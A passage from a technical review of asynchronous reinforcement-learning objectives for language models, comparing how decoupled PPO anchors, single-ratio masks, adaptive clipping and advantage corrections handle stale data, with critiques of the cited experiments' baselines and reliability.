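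RLinf's *Async Proximal Policy Optimization (Async PPO)* describes the same choice in a training system for embodied tasks, such as controlling a simulated robot. The trainer can either recompute the anchor from the current weights or interpolate it using version numbers. The developers recommend recomputation as the more stable default and describe interpolation as faster but more sensitive to stale data. For more speed, they suggest first assigning the hardware better, then running more environments, then raising the staleness limit modestly, for example from one to two, and turning recomputation off only after that.

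They give no experiments to support this order, but it suits their setting. A slow simulator often holds up training in embodied tasks, and saving a forward pass doesn't make the simulator faster. Interpolation might also offer little at their recommended staleness limit of one. If RLinf uses the same formula as AReaL, the interpolated anchor for data one version old is the behaviour policy.

### When the old weights are gone

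Guan and colleagues want the training engine's probability for each token under the same version of the weights that sampled it. They call these values "old logits", after the raw network outputs from which a model computes probabilities. The trainer could have done the computation that Li and colleagues skip, but it often can't do this one, because it may have overwritten those weights by the time a response arrives. If several versions generated parts of a response, the trainer needs the weights of each one.

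With these values, the trainer could split the importance ratio into two factors, one due to differences between the engines and one due to learning since the token was sampled. Guan and colleagues limit each separately. They mask tokens whose first factor falls outside a narrow range around 1, and they apply PPO's clipping to the second factor.

Without the old weights, a system usually computes both parts from a more recent policy. Their product is still correct, but the part meant to measure the difference between the engines now includes some learning. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.1000, and the training engine would have given it 0.1005 with the same weights. The ratio is 1.005, so a mask from 0.99 to 1.01 keeps the token. If the more recent policy gives it 0.1030, the ratio becomes 1.03, and the mask drops the token because of learning, even though the engines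 differ by only 0.5%. The clipped ratio then covers only the learning that happened after that policy.

Interpolation doesn't repair this, because both factors are still functions of the total ratio. Guan and colleagues give an example in which a token's age determines whether the mask or clipping acts first, even though their settings stay the same. The mask range is 0.990 to 1.010, the clipping range is 0.997 to 1.004, and the old policy has a weight of $1/(n+1)$ at a lag of $n$ versions. At a lag of one, the mask allows the total ratio to reach 1.020, but clipping stops a token with a positive advantage at 1.008, so clipping acts first. At a lag of three, the mask's limit is 1.013 and the clipping limit is 1.016, so the mask acts first.

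They propose three ways to get the exact values:

- The trainer can save past weights and reload the right version for each token. With up to five saved versions, this added an average of 95 seconds per step for Qwen3-4B and 178 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, mostly for loading old weights and running them over the data.
- A separate copy of the model can compute the old probabilities while the trainer updates the main one. With twice as many resources for training as for the copy, this cut the time per step from 305 to 284 seconds. With three times as many, it raised the time from 237 to 254 seconds, because the trainer finished in 206 seconds and the copy needed 243.
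- The system can interrupt generation before each update and run the weights over the unfinished responses while it still has them. This needs no stored weights, but generation stops in the meantime. AReaL already interrupts generation to load new weights, so the change would be smaller there. The published timings don't cover this option.

The timings for saved weights are rough. Guan and colleagues' summary table lists only 25 and 150 extra seconds for the two models. Both measured runs ended early when a process failed, after 77 steps for the smaller model and 11 for the larger. The logs don't show whether saving the weights caused the failures.

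Their lower-compute repair is the moving-average anchor with occasional resets. It still needs a forward pass, so it saves less time than interpolation. They list its extra time as 8 seconds for the smaller model and 34 seconds for the larger. The success rates in the table are averages over the five groups of test tasks.

| Anchor | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever weights the trainer had | 39.4 | 42.3 |
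| Linear interpolation | 39.5 | 43.1 |
| Moving average | 42.6 | 46.9 |
| Saved old weights | 44.2 | 47.8 |

Interpolation did about as well as the trainer's available weights, as it did in the A-3PO tests. It did better in five of the ten comparisons.

These results seem to contradict the case for decoupled PPO, because the anchor as old as the data did best and the recent one did worst. One possible explanation is the narrow mask, which tolerates a change of only 1%. With a recent anchor, this mask makes the trainer discard many useful tokens, whereas a cap of 2 or 5 would keep nearly all of them. Another is that the anchor may have had no effect in the baseline. Guan and colleagues avoided reusing batches where possible, and if the trainer took one gradient step per batch and anchored on its latest weights, clipping never took effect. Repeating the comparison with a loose cap and several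 gradient steps per batch would test both explanations.

The mask and the clipping range also interacted when the old probabilities were exact. In runs with saved weights on the 4B model, Guan and colleagues loosened the clipping range and kept the mask fixed. This changed the share of tokens the mask removed, because looser clipping let the policy move further early in training. A looser mask sped up early learning but made later training less stable, while the strictest mask, at 1.002, gave the slowest and steadiest progress.

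## Is a separate anchor needed? The single-ratio alternatives of 2026

In tests by Guan and colleagues, an anchor as old as the data did at least as well as a recent one. Several other methods from 2026 have no separate anchor and compare the current policy with the policy that sampled the data, using the single ratio $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{behav}}$.

In most of these methods, the gradient from one token has the form

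$$g=m\,\rho\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta,$$

where $m$ is 1 if the token takes part in the update and 0 if it doesn't. The factor $\rho$ is the correct importance weight. The decoupled objective has the same gradient, because the anchor cancels inside the clipping range, but its $m$ depends on $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{prox}}$. The single-ratio methods set $m$ from the current and behaviour policies' probabilities alone. The disagreement is therefore about which tokens to leave out of an update, and whether the trainer needs a third probability to decide.

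### The objections to a third policy

Recomputing the anchor takes about a quarter of the trainer's computation, but Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) drop the anchor for a different reason in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. In their account of decoupled PPO, the anchor should be the exact policy that generated each token. They consider this infeasible because the trainer would have to keep a long history of checkpoints, and they regard the usual substitute, the latest policy, as inaccurate.

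This objection applies to the "old logits" that Guan and colleagues wanted, but not to the 2021 objective, where the sampler's recorded probabilities already represent the behaviour policy and the anchor only has to be recent. AReaL needs no old checkpoints, and its latest weights are the intended anchor rather than a poor estimate of some other policy.

Another objection is that the behaviour weight can become extreme. A single-ratio method can prevent this by dropping every token whose ratio falls outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.28, so that no token's gradient exceeds 1.28 times its normal size. Decoupled trainers set a looser limit by capping the behaviour weight at 2 or 5.

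The theoretical objection is that an update has to stay close to the data, whatever the anchor. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, start from a performance guarantee for responses of finite length:

$$J(\pi_\theta)-J(\pi_{\text{behav}})\;\ge\;L(\pi_\theta)-4\xi\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_{\text{behav}},\pi_\theta\big)\Big].$$

Here $L$ is a surrogate computed from the sampled responses, $\xi$ is the largest possible absolute reward, and the sum runs over the tokens of a response. At each position, the total variation equals half the average of $|\rho-1|$ over tokens sampled from the behaviour policy. The penalty therefore depends on how far the single ratio is from 1 and involves no anchor. Hilton and colleagues rejected this traditional argument.

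The guarantee is weaker support than it seems. It compares the new policy with the one that sampled the data. If that policy is eight versions old, an update could satisfy the inequality and still make the model worse than its latest version. The penalty is also too large to guarantee anything for long responses. In Yang and colleagues' best reported run, the average of $|\log\rho|$ was 0.0056, which implies a total variation of about 0.0028 per token. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the penalty would be about $11\xi$, but two policies' average rewards can differ by at most $2\xi$. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that clipping doesn't enforce the bound, because it depends only on the probabilities of the sampled token, not those of the rest of the vocabulary.

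### A two-sided mask

Hou and colleagues' method, single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO), gives each token the contribution

$$f(\rho)\,A\log\pi_\theta,\qquad f(\rho)=\begin{cases}\rho & \text{if } 1-\epsilon_l<\rho<1+\epsilon_h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $f$ held constant during differentiation, as in verl's bypass mode. PPO keeps a bad token whose probability has risen too far, because its gradient pushes the probability back down. SAO drops it. This protects the update from a bad token with a ratio of 900, but it also discards the signal that would correct the mistake.

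Hou and colleagues call their mask strict, but for mathematics they set $\epsilon_l=0.3$ and $\epsilon_h=5$, so a token stays in the update until it is six times as likely as when the sampler chose it. For coding, the range is 0.2 to 4. These upper limits are much closer to asyncwebrl's cap of 5 on the behaviour weight than to a clipping range of 20%.

SAO also takes one policy step per batch. Under that schedule, a recomputed anchor never clips anything, and the decoupled gradient is also $\rho A\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, apart from the cap. SAO's policy objective is therefore almost the same as the decoupled objective under that schedule, except that SAO adds a lower limit. Dropping the anchor in this case saves a forward pass with no downside.

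The "single rollout" in SAO's name means that it samples one response per prompt. Under GRPO, finished responses go stale while they wait for the slowest response to the same prompt. SAO trains on each response without waiting for others and estimates advantages with a value network. To keep that network accurate, the trainer updates it twice for each policy step and freezes its attention layers.

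Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to solve mathematics problems with Python. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and its last valid score on AIME2025 was 84.2%. GRPO with the mask trained stably and reached 93.5%, and the full method, SAO, reached 97.3%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the model started at 23.0% and reached 27.0% with masked GRPO and 29.8% with SAO. SAO also worked at large scale, in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

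The experiment included no decoupled baseline, so the jump from 84.2% to 93.5% isn't evidence against a separate anchor. The GRPO baseline used the latest old policy in its importance ratio. If the trainer divided by that policy's recomputed probabilities instead of the sampler's, the baseline treated the recent policy as both the behavior policy and the anchor, a setup that made PPO highly unstable on Procgen. VAPO, a PPO recipe with a value network, collapsed after about 90 steps while almost none of its tokens were clipped, which would also fit a ratio against recomputed probabilities. SAO's mask both introduces the correct importance weight and removes extreme tokens, and the weight alone might explain much of the improvement.

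### A different anchor for each response

*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system developed at Meituan. The system uses the standard clipped objective, with the behaviour policy as both the denominator of the ratio and the anchor for the update. Its generation cluster keeps several versions of the model running at once, and each response finishes under the version that began it. The denominator is the probability under that version, so a batch with responses from versions 7, 8 and 9 has three different centres for its clipping range. A sliding window limits how many versions old a response can be.

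This design is mainly meant to increase speed. Because the weights never change during a response, DORA avoids the recomputation that AReaL needs after each interruption. Training Qwen2.5-32B on 128 GPUs, DORA had 2.12 times the throughput of synchronous training and 1.11 times that of a system that continues unfinished responses with new weights.

With staleness limits of one and three versions, the average training reward over 100 steps stayed close to that of synchronous training, though learning was moderately slower with a limit of three. An old anchor would slow learning, as it did on Procgen, but older data could also slow it by itself. Distinguishing the two causes would require a decoupled run.

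DORA is still good evidence that a separate anchor is unnecessary at short lags, which agrees with AReaL's results at a staleness of one. Meituan has used DORA as its default system since 2025 and has trained a model with about 500 billion parameters on it. Hu and colleagues criticize DORA for relying on PPO's clipping and a manually set staleness limit.

### Narrower limits for stale tokens

Yang and colleagues keep PPO's one-sided clipping but change its width. Their method, the Staleness-Adaptive Trust Region (SAT), first finds the 90th percentile $q$ of $|\log\rho|$ over all tokens in the batch. For a token beyond $q$, it multiplies the width of the clipping range, on the side towards which the token has moved, by

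$$c=\frac{1}{1+(|\log\rho|/q)^2}.$$

The width is halved just beyond $q$ and falls to a tenth at $3q$. All other tokens keep the normal range of 0.2.

Because $c$ depends on the token's own ratio, this rule is simpler than it looks. A good token beyond $q$ loses its gradient when

$$\rho-1>\frac{0.2}{1+(\log\rho/q)^2}.$$

As $\rho$ rises above 1, the left-hand side grows and the right-hand side shrinks, so they cross exactly once. A good token loses its gradient exactly when its ratio is above that crossing point. SAT therefore gives the same gradients as PPO centred on the behaviour policy, with one clipping range for the whole batch. The table gives the upper limit calculated from the formula for different values of $q$.

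| 90th percentile of $\lvert\log\rho\rvert$ | Upper limit on $\rho$ for good tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.026 |
| 0.03 | 1.052 |
| 0.10 | 1.105 |
| 0.15 | 1.162 |
| 0.19 or more | 1.200 |

The limit is always at least as tight as PPO's, but it widens as the batch becomes more mismatched. A batch in which most tokens have hardly changed gets the tightest limit, and a very stale batch gets the ordinary one. SAT is therefore "staleness-adaptive" only within a batch, where it removes the tokens that have moved most. Yang and colleagues note that the method responds to the shape of each batch rather than to an absolute level of mismatch, so the limit need not tighten as the lag grows.

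A-3PO, the interpolated anchor, does the opposite and widens the range for each version a token is out of date. The two methods make different assumptions about why a ratio is far from 1. A-3PO in effect attributes the whole ratio to learning at a steady pace, so it allows an older token's ratio to be further from 1. SAT ignores the token's age and treats an unusually large ratio as a warning, whether it comes from learning or from differences between the engines. A recomputed anchor needs neither assumption, because the ratio to it measures only the movement during the current update.

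The next table gives the factor that multiplies $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ at the start of an update for a token that the model sampled with probability 0.10 four versions ago. It covers current probabilities of 0.115 and 0.20, each with advantages of +1 and −1. The SAT row assumes $q=0.03$, and any clipping uses a range of 0.2.

| Objective | Good token, 0.115 | Bad token, 0.115 | Good token, 0.20 | Bad token, 0.20 |
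|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO centred on the behaviour policy | 1.15 | −1.15 | 0 | −2.0 |
| SAT | 0 | −1.15 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Mask from 0.8 to 1.28 | 1.15 | −1.15 | 0 | 0 |
| SAO's mask for mathematics | 1.15 | −1.15 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Interpolated anchor | 1.15 | −1.15 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Recomputed anchor | 1.15 | −1.15 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

SAT drops the good token after a change of only 15%, which could easily be useful learning. It keeps the bad token in both cases and gives it the full weight of 2 in the second, so it does not limit extreme weights on bad tokens.

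Yang and colleagues tested SAT on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model. The sampler received new weights after every trainer step (lag 1) or every eight steps (lag 8). They combined SAT with two other changes, GSPO and rollout routing replay (R3). GSPO replaces the token ratios with their geometric mean, which gives one ratio for the whole response. R3 makes the trainer use the same experts as the sampler. The table shows the best AIME24 score of each run.

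| Base method | Lag 1 | Lag 1 with SAT | Lag 8 | Lag 8 with SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.25 | 32.71 | 30.17 | 32.08 |
| GSPO | 32.25 | 34.17 | 31.46 | 32.71 |
| GRPO with R3 | 31.83 | 33.75 | 29.58 | 33.13 |
| GSPO with R3 | 34.00 | 35.83 | 33.13 | 34.79 |

The headline gain of 4.58 points at lag 1 is for SAT, GSPO and R3 combined, measured against plain GRPO. SAT alone added between 1.3 and 3.6 points, and it helped in all eight pairs, which is better evidence than any single gap. At lag 8, the GRPO and GSPO runs without SAT later collapsed, while those with SAT did not. But each score is the best of more than a hundred evaluations on 30 problems from a single training run.

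A fixed, narrower clipping range would have been a useful control, since SAT in effect chooses a range for each batch. The control matters most for GSPO. The average $|\log\rho|$ per token was about 0.01, so the geometric mean over a response would rarely differ from 1 by 20%. The GSPO baselines therefore probably clipped almost nothing, and part of SAT's gain over them may come from having a limit that takes effect at all.

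The experiment had no decoupled run with an active anchor either. The closest setup was GRPO with truncated importance weights, which scored 31.62 at lag 1 and 31.46 at lag 8. SAT with GRPO scored 1.1 points higher at lag 1 and 0.6 points higher at lag 8. With one run each, these differences are too small to mean much.

### A penalty on the gap

Another way to do without an anchor is to penalise any difference between the trainer's probabilities and the sampler's. Hu, Chennakesavalu and colleagues (2026) used such an objective, called IPO, in *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling* to teach a 35-billion-parameter model to design candidate drug molecules. Scoring a molecule can be slow, so they trained asynchronously and let the sampler fall at most two steps behind the trainer.

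Apart from averaging, each token contributes the following to the loss, which the trainer minimises:

$$-A\,\rho\;\mathbf{1}\big\{|\pi_\theta-\pi_{\text{behav}}|\le\epsilon\big\}+\beta\,(\log\rho)^2,\qquad \beta=0.001.$$

The ratio $\rho$ corrects for the tokens having been sampled from the behaviour policy. The mask and the penalty both measure distance from that same policy, so it is also the anchor. For small policy changes, the average of $(\log\rho)^2$ is about twice the KL divergence, so the penalty is close to the KL penalty in PPO's original objective, with the behaviour policy as the anchor and a coefficient of 0.002.

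A KL penalty with an old anchor pulls the policy back starting with the first gradient step, but here the pull is tiny. For the token whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.20, the penalty's factor is $2\times0.001\times\log 2$, or about 0.0014, compared with 2.0 from the policy gradient at an advantage of 1. The penalty matters mainly for masked tokens, because their only remaining gradient pulls them back towards the old probability. The lag is also at most two steps, so the penalty has little progress to undo.

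The mask uses the difference between two probabilities, whereas PPO uses their ratio. With a threshold of 0.001, a token that went from 0.0001 to 0.001 would stay in with a weight of 10, while a token that went from 0.500 to 0.502 would drop out, although its ratio is only 1.004. The rationale is that total variation adds up differences in probability, so a rare token contributes little to it even when its ratio is large. But the rule puts no useful limit on the weights. IPO caps $\log\rho$ at 10, which still allows a weight of about 22,000, so dropping the anchor doesn't by itself solve the problem of extreme weights.

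Yang and colleagues also evaluated a related method, DPPO, which applies the same test but drops a token only when the update would move it further from the behaviour policy. With a threshold of 0.001, DPPO scored 33.96 at lag 1 and 32.71 at lag 8, about 2.6 points above plain GRPO at both lags. The drug-design work doesn't compare IPO with any other loss, so it shows only that such a penalty can work when the lag is very short.

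### The decoupled objective as a baseline

*COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, because one of its baselines is AReaL's decoupled objective. Its method, Coupled Off-Policy Correction (COPC), starts from a problem that none of the objectives above addresses. A token's advantage depends on the tokens that follow it, which the old policy generated.

Suppose the old policy chose a promising first step but finished the solution correctly only 20% of the time, while the current policy would finish it correctly 80% of the time. The old data make the step look worse than it is under the current policy. The behaviour weight corrects for how often the old policy chose the step, but it doesn't correct the estimate of the step's value. Hu and colleagues call this problem advantage staleness.

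COPC masks tokens as SAO does, with a range of 0.8 to 1.28. It also corrects the advantages, in a similar way to IMPALA's V-trace. A value network predicts the final reward before and after each token, and the difference $\delta_j$ between successive predictions, plus any reward received, is the token's contribution. COPC weights the later contributions by their ratios, clipped to the same range:

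$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\sum_{j>t}\mathrm{clip}(\rho_j,\,0.8,\,1.28)\,\delta_j.$$

As with V-trace, the correction is partial. Hu and colleagues prove that the value estimates converge to those of an intermediate policy, between the old and current ones. If the example token has only one alternative, whose probability has fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, the intermediate policy chooses the example token with probability $0.128/0.928\approx0.138$, compared with 0.10 for the old policy and 0.20 for the current one.

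They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with a code interpreter, at a maximum staleness of 8, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on answering questions with a search tool, at a maximum staleness of 14. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks and seven search benchmarks. They don't state how many seeds they used.

| Method | How it handles stale tokens | Mathematics | Search |
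|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Clipping | 43.63 | 37.40 |
| V-trace | Truncated weights, corrected advantages | 45.35 | 37.80 |
| DAPO | Clipping, advantages from groups of responses | 46.35 | 41.29 |
| SAO | Mask, one response per prompt | 47.85 | 39.77 |
| COPC without corrected advantages | Mask | 48.11 | 40.80 |
| AReaL | Decoupled objective, weights above 5 dropped | 48.26 | 41.80 |
| COPC | Mask, corrected advantages | 50.29 | 44.57 |

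COPC beat the decoupled objective by 2.0 points on mathematics and 2.8 on search. But without its corrected advantages, it scored lower than the decoupled objective, by 0.15 points on mathematics and 1.0 on search. The gain therefore came from correcting the advantages, and a decoupled trainer with a value network could correct its advantages in the same way. Among the methods that used uncorrected advantages, the decoupled objective did best on both tasks.

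Its lead over the single-ratio mask is too small to show that it performs better. Judging by the search scores, most of the test sets have about 500 questions, which would give each average a standard error of about one point before any variation between training runs. On this evidence, the two approaches perform about equally well at these lags.

The anchor also had little chance to matter in this comparison. The AReaL runs took two gradient steps on each batch of 1,024 responses, while the default for the other methods was one step on 512. The anchor could therefore affect only the second step, when few tokens can have left the range of 0.8 to 1.28, so the AReaL runs were close to a plain policy gradient with exact weights up to 5. Keeping tokens with ratios between 1.28 and 5 worked about as well as dropping them.

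Some other details favour COPC or make the comparison harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues varied COPC's two settings in a sweep scored on AIME25, one of the five mathematics benchmarks, but describe none for the baselines. The SAO runs used the narrow mask of 0.8 to 1.28, whereas Hou and colleagues had used 0.7 to 6 for mathematics. On the search task, most of the asynchronous baselines collapsed late in training, while COPC stayed stable. COPC also trained stably at a staleness of 64, but there were no baselines at that lag, so the run doesn't show whether an anchor would have helped.

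Hu and colleagues also describe two methods that control the variance of the importance weights. M2PO limits the average of the squared weights, and VCPO lowers the learning rate when a few samples carry most of the total weight. Both methods address noise in the importance correction, and this noise is also present in a decoupled trainer.

### How reliable the comparisons are

*Probe the Harness* shows how easily such rankings can reverse. It started as a test of SAN, a method that uses neither the sampler's probabilities nor an anchor. SAN compares each token's surprisal (the negative log of its probability under the current policy) with the response's average and gives less weight to tokens above it. SAN initially beat truncated importance sampling (TIS) and PPO in two training programs. A line-by-line review of the code and logs then found four faults.

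One problem was the recomputed denominator, which had switched off PPO's clipping. Another was that the random seed for the data order never reached the TIS runs, so three runs meant to use different orders had all used the same one. With the intended seeds, SAN and its variants led TIS by an average of only 0.9 points when the sampler received new weights every 64 updates, and TIS was ahead for one of the three orders.

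The third fault changed the result most. One of the programs simulated staleness with a queue, and while the queue filled, the trainer used the same 48 responses for its first 33 updates. All four TIS runs later fell to a reward of almost zero. When every update had new responses of the same age, TIS reached a reward of 0.70 and an accuracy of 67 to 68%. SAN was still more accurate, at 75 to 77%. The fourth fault was that two of SAN's variants did not match their written formulas, which left the scores unchanged but changed what they meant.

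The recommended checks include logging the ratio to the sampler's recorded probabilities, confirming each run's seed and data, and reporting differences seed by seed. The comparisons in this section mostly lack that information. Hu and colleagues describe their PPO baseline as having no explicit off-policy correction, although their formula for PPO divides by the behaviour policy. Yang and colleagues also define $\rho$ with the sampler's probabilities, but their list of settings marks GRPO and GSPO as not needing those probabilities. In both cases it is unclear whether the baseline had correct weights and an old anchor, or a recent anchor and no behaviour weight. Only a failure of the first kind would be evidence about where the anchor should be.

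Which method appears stable can also depend on the learning rate. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters using GRPO with no extra correction for staleness, varying the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of updates $S$ between deliveries of new weights to the sampler. The largest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to $1/S$.

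Their explanation starts with the distance the weights have moved since the last delivery, which is the sum of the updates in between, each scaled by the learning rate. Under certain smoothness conditions, the error that stale data add to the gradient is at most proportional to this distance, so it can grow with $S\eta$. A lag of eight versions can therefore be harmless at one learning rate but make training fail at a higher one. This supports the view that distance from the data matters, but it doesn't count against limiting speed, because the distance is the speed multiplied by the lag.

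Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before the collapse was roughly proportional to $1/\eta$, and in the Llama models it hardly depended on $S$. Halving the learning rate may therefore only double the time before a run fails, so a short comparison can miss a collapse. DORA's convergence test lasted 100 steps, whereas the baselines in the SAO and SAT experiments collapsed after about 90 to 430 steps.

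Song and colleagues didn't test a decoupled objective. Repeating their sweep once with a decoupled objective and once with a single-ratio mask would show whether either allows a larger product of lag and learning rate before training fails. The runs would need several gradient steps per batch, so that the policy could move away from a recomputed anchor.
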